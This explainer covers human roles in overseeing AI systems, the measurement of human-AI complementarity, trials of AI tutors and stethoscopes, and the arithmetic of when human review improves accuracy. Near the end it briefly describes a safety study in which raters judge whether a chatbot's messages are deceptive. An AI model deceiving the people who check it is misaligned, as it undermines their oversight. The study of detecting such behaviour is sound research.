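# Human involvement in AI systems and its effect on outcomes

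## The roles people play in AI systems and how their contribution is measured

Human involvement in AI systems covers how people use, check, supervise and direct software that produces predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. Such software seldom runs without people. They choose to buy it, enter the data, read the output and can usually overrule it. What they do changes the result, so the same software can improve one group's decisions and worsen another's. Researchers try to establish when each happens and how large the difference is. They draw on psychology, law, computer science and studies of autopilots and control rooms, and these fields use terms in different ways.

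*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee the system. Its example is a hospital that buys a tool for reading head CT scans. The tool looks for bleeding inside the skull, marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. Four roles are worth distinguishing.

### Users, reviewers, monitors and managers

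A user makes a decision with the tool's output as one input among several. For example, an emergency doctor looks at the scan with the tool's marks on it, considers the patient's condition and decides on treatment. A reviewer has the narrower job of accepting or rejecting finished work, such as a radiologist who must sign each complete report the tool drafts before it reaches the ward. Both arrangements are called *human in the loop*, which means that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect.

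A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. For example, the tool might reorder the queue of waiting scans, moving likely bleeds to the top, while a duty radiologist watches the list and can move a scan back. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Their best illustration comes from a well-known scale of automation levels. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; at the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. If a colleague calls the radiologist away before they respond, the output is held up under the approval rule but goes through under the veto rule.

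The manager, who may be a head of department or a safety officer, sees few individual scans but sets the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm, decides for which patients the hospital will use it, reads the monthly totals of misses and false alarms, and can withdraw it. Baum and Laux class periodic log review and limits set in advance as forms of on-the-loop control, with the difference that they can change only later decisions, not the one on the current scan. Sometimes no faster control is possible. A car's emergency brake, for example, acts too quickly for a driver to correct, so people can influence it only beforehand, through the settings that determine when it activates.

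The manager's role has no settled name. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "human in command" and includes in it the decision not to use a system at all. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses "human over the loop" as a synonym for "on the loop" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, although the phrase sounds like another name for the manager's role. "In the loop" also has more than one meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action with serious consequences, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material for the model. Readers who see the phrase in a policy document should check which meaning is intended.

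*Human oversight* is the broadest of the terms. It covers any arrangement that gives a person the task and the power to check, correct or stop an AI system. Reviewers, monitors and managers can all exercise oversight, but they can also hold the position without exercising it. A radiologist who signs every report unread is still a gate, since no report leaves without the signature, but is not checking the tool. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for prepared people on the loop, which is narrower than common usage, and legal texts have their own definitions.

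One person often holds two roles. The radiologist who reads scans with the tool is usually also the person the hospital expects to notice when the tool starts to go wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict here, because working inside a process reduces the distance a person needs to judge it, and they propose a second, independent overseer higher up. Gaube and colleagues describe similar layers of oversight, in which a radiologist corrects a single report, developers watch for a slow decline in the tool's performance and retrain it, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts.

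### Three baselines

Finding out whether any of these people add something requires measuring how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the person does with the AI.

In an invented example, the hospital collects 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses. The radiologist alone reads 800 correctly, the tool alone reads 900, and the radiologist with the tool reads 860. Using both is a success compared with the radiologist alone, because it gets 60 more scans right, but a failure compared with the tool alone, which gets 40 more right than the two together. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead even if all its figures are correct.

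*Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Complementarity* means that the person with AI also does better than the AI alone. The hospital achieves augmentation, but the pair would need more than 900 for complementarity.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts the stricter condition in symbols. Let X be the truth, H the person's own answer, A the AI's answer and F the final answer after the two have interacted. The pair must then satisfy

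Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

The left-hand inequality alone is augmentation. That paper and several others call the two inequalities together "synergy". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the same idea "complementarity" and writes it in terms of losses, requiring the assisted person's loss to be lower than both the unassisted person's loss and the AI's loss.

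In experiments, people working with an AI sometimes outperform both the people alone and the AI alone, a result called complementarity, and sometimes do not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the task changed while the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI stayed the same. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Only the bird task showed complementarity. On the hotel reviews, the combination scored 14 points higher than people alone but still lower than the AI alone.

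Most studies don't measure how the AI performs alone, so they can't show whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those comparisons included the AI alone. Across the whole set, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Across the 171, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second average is less reliable because the experiments that measured the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, leaving this baseline out of about nine in ten comparisons makes the overall results look better than they should.

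Leaving out the AI's performance on its own is reasonable in some cases. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a hospital mainly wants to know whether its radiologists do better with the tool than without it. Some other tasks can be done only by a person and an AI together. But when a tool gives its own answer, as the scan reader does, its performance alone takes little work to compute, and the hospital can use it to see how much correct advice its staff are rejecting.

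### Overreliance and underreliance

The tool was right on 900 scans and wrong on 100. The radiologist replaced 80 of the right answers with wrong ones and corrected 40 of the wrong answers, which left 900 − 80 + 40 = 860 correct answers. The 60 wrong answers that the radiologist let stand are cases of *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. The 80 right answers that the radiologist replaced are cases of *underreliance*, which means rejecting AI output that is right. When overreliance comes from a general tendency to favour automated advice, researchers call it automation bias.

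Telling a radiologist to trust an AI tool more would probably lead them to accept more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. This is why researchers have grown wary of measuring trust at all. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that researchers can observe case by case. The two can easily differ. For example, a doctor may distrust the tool but follow it anyway because there is no time to do otherwise. The review adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

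Researchers usually measure a person's contribution by recording their answer, showing them the AI's advice, and recording their answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four results that matter, which arise when only the person or only the AI is right at first.

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
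| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

The grid omits cases in which the person and the tool make the same mistake. If a radiologist misses a bleed and then sees output from the tool that also misses it, the radiologist has accepted a wrong output, but the case appears in none of the four cells. The method also needs the person's answer from before they see the tool's output, so it can't be used in a hospital where the tool's marks appear together with the image.

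Measured rates of overreliance and underreliance also depend heavily on the situation and on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment on teams answering questions with the help of two AI advisers. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from correct advice (underreliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (overreliance). These percentages have different denominators, so the higher figure doesn't by itself make underreliance the larger problem. Both rates were also much higher in some situations. Overreliance passed 10% when the two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, and underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's own wrong answer.

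*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some experiments only check whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. The hospital's tool would pass that check, and its 60 uncorrected errors and 80 spoiled answers would go unnoticed.

### Outcomes other than accuracy

All these figures count correct answers, but patients also care about the kind of error. If 100 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed, a team that misses 20 bleeds and raises 120 false alarms gets 860 scans right. A team that misses 80 bleeds and raises 60 false alarms has the same accuracy, but most people would want the first team to read their own scan because it misses fewer bleeds.

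Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its effect on the likelihood and severity of harm. The PDPC asks organisations to weigh both before deciding how closely to involve people. An online shop's grocery recommendations can run without a human in the loop because mistakes do little harm, but the PDPC advises that a person be able to take control of safety-critical systems.

Fairness is hard to judge from individual cases. If most of the missed bleeds were in elderly patients, no single scan would show it, and the reviewer, who signs reports one by one, would be unlikely to notice. The manager therefore has to check the totals by group.

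Human involvement can also add cost and delay. A second radiologist on every scan might catch more errors, but would have to be paid and would delay treatment for a condition that delay makes worse. The PDPC observes that human approval is not feasible in high-speed financial trading. Averages over many studies are little help with such trade-offs. Vaccaro and colleagues convert speed, accuracy and creative quality to a common scale to pool them, but warn that this does not make the gains equivalent for practical decisions.

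Accountability is a separate benefit. After a missed bleed, the patient needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, and the European Commission lists audits and accessible redress among its requirements for trustworthy AI. A signature on the report is not enough to provide this. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A radiologist who has ten seconds for each report is in that position.

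The last outcome is the person's own skill, which also affects measurement because it changes one of the baselines. The radiologist who scores 800 unaided this year might score 830 unaided after three years with the tool because they learned from it, or 750 because they stopped practising. The loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation is called *deskilling*, and a one-day experiment cannot detect it. Baum and Laux describe a subtler change in an intensive-care clinician who has come to assess risk the way a warning system does. The clinician can still overrule the system, but their judgement is no longer fully independent of it.

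### Why laboratory, simulation and field results differ

Laboratory studies mostly test people unlike the radiologist. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI in place of a working one. A simulated AI lets researchers decide in advance when the advice will be wrong, which makes errors easier to count, but the errors may not occur as they would in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. Laboratory studies also differ from practice in how long people use the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the pessimistic average for human-AI pairs to too little attention to human learning. A radiologist who works with one tool for a year could learn its weaknesses, provided someone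 reports back which scans it got wrong.

Simulated users, in which a language model plays the person, are a cheaper substitute, but they tend to make the system under test look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 real people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators facing the same AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other software. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, against 92.7 for people compared with one another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) adds that simulated users hide differences between demographic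 groups, which makes them poorly suited to studying fairness.

Field trials involve the intended users and cases, with real consequences. They also include productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, which most laboratory studies leave out. However, their baselines are weak. The correct reading of a scan may not be known for weeks, if ever, and few hospitals would let the tool treat patients by itself for the sake of a comparison. A field trial can therefore often establish augmentation but has to leave complementarity open.

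## The argument that people and institutions decide whether AI does good

Field trials also bear on a broader claim, that the people and institutions around an AI system, not the technology alone, decide whether it does good. Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha, researchers at Cornell University, argued this in *Why AI alone cannot fix social problems*, an essay published in the online magazine Rest of World in April 2026. They accept that AI can raise productivity but argue, according to a summary in Developments Today's *The strongest critique of “AI will fix it” is not anti-technology*, that bringing AI to an underserved community is not the same as solving its problems. A tool may speed up a task without fixing what made the service bad, such as a shortage of staff. *AI is not a magic wand and it won’t fix your problems* quotes a passage in which they write that AI often treats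 the symptoms of a struggling public service and leaves the causes in place.

### Eight deployments

Dennison and Vashistha had already studied such projects with two colleagues at Microsoft Research. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2025), they interviewed 17 people who had built or run eight AI systems in health care, farming, education and law. The systems covered seven countries and 18 languages, and ranged in size from fewer than 500 users to about 350,000.

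Two health chatbots in India use a language model to answer questions from documents that experts have checked, and both let people speak or type in their own language. One of them, CataractBot, serves about 2,000 eye-surgery patients, and a doctor reviews every answer before the patient receives it. Questions that the documents don't cover go to the patient's own doctor. The doctors had already been answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so the bot reduced work they were already doing. Replies could be slow, but patients expected that of a busy doctor.

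ASHABot serves about 5,000 health workers, who usually need an answer while they are dealing with a patient. When its documents didn't adequately answer a question, the software sent the question to several local experts over WhatsApp and merged their replies. The experts had full workloads and some gaps in their knowledge. They often replied too late, after the health worker had looked elsewhere or left the patient without guidance.

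Dennison and colleagues conclude that AI strengthens the capacity an institution already has but can't make up for capacity it lacks. They connect this to an older argument by Kentaro Toyama, who has written about technology in development projects. Toyama argued that technology amplifies existing intent and capacity. They also discuss One Laptop per Child, which supplied cheap laptops to schoolchildren. Many of the laptops sat unused or were used to play games, because teachers had no training and schools lacked electricity or internet access.

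PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, had the capacity that ASHABot lacked. It receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. A small classifier, trained on roughly 100,000 hand-labelled messages, screens each question for risk. The AI answers about 80% of the questions, and a staffed help desk takes the remaining 2,400 or so, including the riskiest, which the service could not send anywhere else.

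Arrangements like this take a lot of work to maintain. Shiksha Copilot drafts lesson plans for Indian teachers. Teachers have to review about 4,800 plans in each state that uses it, or about 800 for each of six grades, and start again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts doubted that this reviewing could continue as the project expanded.

This evidence comes from interviews with people who built or ran the systems, and it includes no measurements of patients' health or pupils' learning. Two of the four researchers had also worked on CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot, though they did not take part in the interviews. The two health chatbots also differ in more than their staffing. ASHABot had the harder job because health workers need answers in the middle of a visit, while patients recovering at home can wait.

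### The direction of technology

The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related argument about an earlier stage, when companies and governments choose which tools to develop. In a lecture reported in MIT's *Who will benefit from AI?* (2023), he said that the gains of the Industrial Revolution took at least 100 years to spread widely. At first, real earnings did not rise, working hours increased by 20%, and textile workers lost much of the autonomy they had enjoyed as independent weavers. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the condition in which higher productivity brings shared prosperity. They argue that it depends on the kind of technology, how employers organise production and how much power workers have. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks the harms he fears come from how companies and governments currently use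 and develop the technology and are not inherent to it.

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) blame the goal they attribute to the leading laboratories, which is to build autonomous systems that outperform people at everything. They say this goal puts capital and decisions in the hands of a small group of engineers. They also argue that improving a machine tends to be beneficial when it is much worse or much better than people at a task, because it is then not a close substitute for them. Near the human level, employers replace people with machines, and the harm to workers offsets some of the employer's gain. A laboratory that tries to match human ability is therefore aiming at the least productive point. Their example of a better choice is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Computers were already better than people at that task, and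 the predictions help medical scientists with their own work.

Later projects have weakened this part of the case. The local projects that Dennison and colleagues describe rely widely on general-purpose models from large American companies, the kind of model that Siddarth and colleagues saw as a misdirected investment. For Shiksha Copilot, GPT-4 writes the lesson plans in English and a smaller Indian model translates them into Kannada, because the Indian model wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. Centralised spending on general ability thus produced models that support the kind of local, cooperative work that the 2021 paper wanted instead.

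In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) draw nine policy directions from this argument, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and investment in health care and education. They want more AI that extends workers' judgement and helps them learn faster. According to The Hamilton Project's account of the launch, Acemoglu divides technologies into five types and says only those that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers.

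The economist Gans complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that the paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. A blog post from AEI, a free-market think tank, *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), objects that a technology's effects on jobs result from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, which no plan from Washington can direct. This is a serious difficulty for Acemoglu, because people's decisions might together determine the outcome without anyone being able to choose it.

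### Trivial, moderate and strong versions

These writers make different versions of the claim. The trivial version is that people design, buy and deploy every AI system, so they are responsible for whatever it does. That is true of any tool, and it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to spend its money on a better model or on training its staff.

The moderate version of the argument is that outcomes depend on both an AI system's capability and how people organize its use. Capability means what the software can do when someone uses it properly. Organizing its use includes deciding who uses it, how much time and training they have, who checks the output, and what happens when the system fails.

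The strong version of this argument is that how people and institutions arrange the use of AI matters more than how capable the AI is. Dennison and colleagues come close to this when they describe human resources as "more critical" to safe and effective outcomes than technological expertise alone. But technological expertise is not quite the same as a model's capability, and their interviews did not compare good models with bad ones.

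The moderate version requires that the same tool give different results in different arrangements, and that the differences be large enough to matter. Someone must also be able to choose the arrangement, or the claim has no practical use. The strong version also requires that changing the arrangement usually make a bigger difference than changing the tool. Both versions have to be tested with trials, because interviews are a poor way to measure the size of these differences.

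### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) enrolled 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone and asked their teachers to build the Gemini tutor into half of each week's lessons for eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, where students used the Khan Academy practice website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses with and without access to a tutor, taught by 30 instructors at a US university.

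| Trial | Students | Arrangement | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Junior secondary, Sierra Leone | Teachers led lessons with the tutor | +0.26 on mathematics tests |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial mathematics, Tennessee | Tutor on hand during individual practice | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| Liu and colleagues | University, United States | Tutor access as part of a course | −0.37 on final grades |

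A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th.

The Tennessee results lend some support to reading the table as a ranking of arrangements, with the teacher-led one at the top. The gains in *One Click Away* resemble those that students get from Khan Academy without AI, possibly because students in the study seldom used the tutor, Khanmigo, and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes similarly low use in a study of another AI tutor. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and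 about five in another.

Limited use can't explain the whole gap, though. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would have produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, about twice what they observed but only about half the effect in Sierra Leone.

The remaining difference could have many causes, because the three trials used different tools, involved different students and measured different outcomes, such as final grades and mathematics test scores. The Sierra Leone trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists just two groups, with 24 classrooms in each. No classroom used Gemini without a teacher leading the lesson, so the trial can't show how much the teacher contributed. Its estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.029 and a plausible range from just above zero to about half a standard deviation. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone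 and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that all the students came from 12 schools in a single district, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

AI tutors can still help university students learn, despite the loss in Liu and colleagues' trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses and adjusted them as students responded. Learning improved, as measured by assessments without AI, such as supervised exams on paper. Perhaps the instructors' control over the tools made the difference, but again the courses, tools and measures all differed from those in Liu and colleagues' trial.

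### Trials that change only the arrangement

A better test keeps the tool fixed and varies how people use it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke did this with 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. One group had only the textbook, another had to read the material independently before using an AI tutor, and another could use the same tutor from the beginning. On average, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations over the textbook alone. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

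A single rule about when students could open the tutor thus made almost as much difference as having a tutor at all, which is good evidence for the first two premises of the moderate version. But making students think for themselves before they got help lowered their scores by at least most of a fifth of a standard deviation, even though it sounds like sensible teaching, so a school that chooses its own arrangement can still choose badly. The exam also followed a single period of study, so it can't show which group would have learned more over a year.

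In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report a similar but larger test, using ordinary practice software with no AI tutor. All 83 government boarding schools in the trial, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, had access to Khan Academy, but the help they received with running it varied. The researchers argue that such software often disappoints because schools have to solve technical problems, rearrange lessons and find time for it while unsure that it works. In their title, they describe the gains from supervised support as "massive".

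Other results are more modest. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics exercises in which students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. This mastery rule alone did not improve scores on a later test, and an AI tutor seems to do little without the rule. The most encouraging results came from building the tutor into the mastery exercises, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material that students had practised.

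The tool and the arrangement are sometimes hard to separate. The Hechinger Report describes a Taiwanese programming course in which every student had the same AI tutor. Some worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and others in a personalised order. A teacher could in principle choose the order, which would make it part of the arrangement, but in this case an algorithm did. The two are easier to separate in breast screening, where a clinic can keep its software and change only the rule that divides scans between software and radiologists.

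### The TRICORDER trial of AI stethoscopes

In a much larger trial, this one in medicine, many doctors hardly used the tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, tested a stethoscope with three algorithms, which look for heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease during a routine appointment. The trial, TRICORDER, covered 205 general practices in the UK. According to Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the researchers randomly assigned 96 practices with 701,933 patients to receive the stethoscope and training. The other 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, carried on as usual.

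Over 12 months, the practices assigned the stethoscope did not detect significantly more heart failure than the others. This comparison includes assigned practices whose doctors did not use the device. Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* nevertheless says the technology worked well. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to many GPs not using the stethoscope consistently. When they used it as intended, they found all three conditions faster and more often.

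The finding about proper use is weaker than the randomised one. Doctors chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope, and they may have used it when they already suspected a heart problem. They would then have found more disease among those patients even if the device were useless. The comparison between the two groups of practices doesn't have this problem, because the practices that received the stethoscope were chosen at random.

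TRICORDER shows that a promising tool can have little effect on a health service, and people often have cases like it in mind when they say that technology is not the obstacle. Bean and colleagues similarly found that members of the public using medical chatbots did far worse than the chatbots could do alone. But the practices in TRICORDER had training as well as the device, so somebody had tried to plan how doctors would use it. Getting hundreds of busy doctors to follow a plan is harder than writing one. Low use may also be partly due to the device itself. If it adds steps to a short appointment, doctors are reluctant partly because of its design, and a better device might increase use even if more training would not.

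### Gains from a better model

In some fields the improvement comes mainly from the software. Agence France-Presse reported in November 2026, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center already had a system for issuing warnings and forecasters who worked with computer models every day, so it could use a better model without reorganising. People still have to act on a warning for the forecast to save anyone, but staff training would not have produced the extra day.

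The eight deployments include similar cases, although Dennison and colleagues use them mostly to show how much the human work matters. The PROMPTS team trained its own language model for African languages, with field partners labelling the data. One of its developers said that waiting a year for commercial models to improve would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers to their questions. The decision was reasonable at the time, but commercial models later outperformed the team's model in Swahili.

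When a model lacks an ability altogether, people can only work around it. FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, operates in a part of Ethiopia where people speak Oromo, which most models don't support. VetBot, which advises Indian farmers on their animals, failed to recognise many Tamil dialect words. Its developers added the words to the model's instructions until there were too many. They then asked farmers to use standard Tamil, which made up for the software's weakness but required the farmers to adapt.

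A good arrangement can also achieve more with a more capable model. *StudentBench* (2026) compared students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test and planned lessons around them. Students learned about as much from the AI as from the human tutors. The researchers had designed the AI's job well, but the model also had to be capable enough to do it as well as a person.

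### Institutions as the cause of harm

The institutions discussed so far mostly meant well but were short of time or staff. Toyama's point about amplification applies to intent as well as capacity, and a well-run organisation with bad aims can do more damage with AI than a badly run one. Siddarth and colleagues give the example of Facebook, a company with plenty of engineers, whose systems for maximising engagement helped fuel a genocide in Myanmar. Acemoglu's examples in the MIT lecture include the cotton gin, which worsened the conditions of slavery in the United States, and China's export of AI surveillance technology to governments in developing countries.

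One reply to the Facebook example is that the profit motive was at fault, and that companies with better incentives could use the same algorithms for better goals. Siddarth and colleagues accept that incentives are part of the problem, but answer that clicks and engagement are poor measures even of profit, since they correlate weakly with customer satisfaction or the intention to return. Companies chose them because they are easy to measure. On this view, the habit of turning a complicated aim into a number for software to maximise is itself harmful. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a company still has to adopt the number and keep using it after the damage becomes visible.

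Good intentions don't fully prevent harm either. The teams behind the eight deployments worked hard on accuracy and on blocking dangerous answers, but they gave no attention to subtler harms such as caste bias because they lacked time and money. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the researcher Abeba Birhane warns that the label "AI for good" can make weak evidence and exploitative practices look better than they are, and urges governments to ask for sound evidence before they adopt such systems.

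These cases are consistent with the claim that people decide what AI does, but they contradict the idea that more human involvement makes outcomes better. Strengthening an institution makes sense only if its aims are worthwhile.

### Which version survives

The moderate version of the argument holds up. Fischer and colleagues kept the tutor the same and got substantially different results by changing one rule, and the Indian trial supports the same conclusion. The argument's weakest premise is that someone can choose how AI is used. A university can set a rule for a tutor fairly easily, but it is harder for a health service to get its doctors to use an AI stethoscope, and whether a government can steer a whole industry is disputed.

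The strong version of this argument fails as a general rule, because the good an AI system does depends on its capability multiplied by how well people and institutions put it to use. Suppose a device finds 80% of heart disease cases when doctors use it, and they use it on 25% of patients with the disease. It then finds 20 of every 100 cases. A perfect device would find 25, while doubling its use would find 40, so the money would be better spent on getting doctors to use it. If doctors already used it on 95% of those patients, it would find 76 cases. Using it on all of them would add only 4, while a perfect device would add 19.

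The numbers are invented, but TRICORDER and the Tennessee schools look like the first situation, and hurricane forecasting looks like the second. Even Fischer and colleagues' result doesn't establish the strong version of the argument, because they compared two ways of using the same tutor and never tested a better or worse one.

Much of the advice to poorer countries assumes that they are in the first situation. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* recommends that funders pay for local infrastructure and skilled staff along with the tools. This advice is probably right for a service like ASHABot, whose experts had no time to answer questions. For the Oromo-speaking farmers, the money would do more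 good if spent on a model that understands Oromo.

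## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A hospital or school that has chosen an AI tool still has to decide whether a person should check its answers. Checking can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is and on the reviewer's *catch rate* and *false override rate*. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

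### When review raises accuracy

Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. The AI is right in a share p of cases, and the person leaves a share 1 − f of those answers alone. The AI is wrong in the other 1 − p, and the person corrects a share c of them. Adding these together gives

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

Without review the accuracy would be p, so review helps only if

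(1 − p)c > pf.

The left-hand side counts the errors that the person removes, and the right-hand side counts the errors that the person adds.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. A model with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 40 of them and spoils 18 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy rises to 92.2%. A model with 98% accuracy makes only 20 errors. The same reviewer corrects 8 of them but spoils about 20 of the 980 right answers, so accuracy falls to 96.8%. The reviewer helps the first model but hurts the second because the second leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

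The condition can also be written as p/(1 − p) < c/f. For this reviewer c/f is 20, so review stops helping once the model gives more than 20 right answers for every wrong one, an accuracy of about 95%. The radiologist in the earlier invented example also caught 40% of the tool's errors, but changed 80 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, a false override rate of almost 9%. That radiologist could improve only a tool with an accuracy below about 82%, and the hospital's tool was already 90% accurate.

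Catching many of a model's errors doesn't prove that a review is worthwhile, because the reviewer may also overturn correct answers. With a model that is 95% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half the errors still lowers accuracy if they overturn more than 2.6% of the correct answers.

The formula weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. With the 98% model, the reviewer adds about two and a half errors for each one removed, so review is still worthwhile if the removed errors are more than two and a half times as harmful as the added ones. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as cases where it may be worth keeping people involved for this reason, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

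### Opportunity and risk

A reviewer can correct an AI only if they know or notice something it got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that is possible. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, many of them similar to the work of checking an AI system. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question separately, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The main AI they were compared with was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

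*Opportunity* is the share of questions on which the people are right and the AI is wrong. *Risk* is the share on which the AI is right and the people are wrong. The results below are for people working without help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

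*Perfect selection* means choosing the right answer whenever either the people or the AI have it. It would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, well above both the AI and the people. No real system can do this, since it would have to know the right answers in advance, but 78.0% is the upper limit on what choosing between the two can achieve.

Adding the risk to the people's accuracy gives the same total, 62.5% + 15.5% = 78%. Perfect selection therefore beats the better of the two, people or AI, by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points. If a person is right on everything the AI gets right and on some other questions too, the risk is zero and the AI adds nothing.

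Shi and colleagues build on the idea that combining people and AI helps only if the two make different mistakes and there is some way to exploit the difference. If a person and an AI are equally accurate but fail on the same questions, neither can correct the other. Shi and colleagues take this idea from two earlier works on the theory, Steyvers and colleagues' *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022) and Hemmer and colleagues' *Complementarity in human–AI collaboration* (2025).

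In this study, people and the AI often got the same questions wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. The actual opportunity was 12.7%, because questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too.

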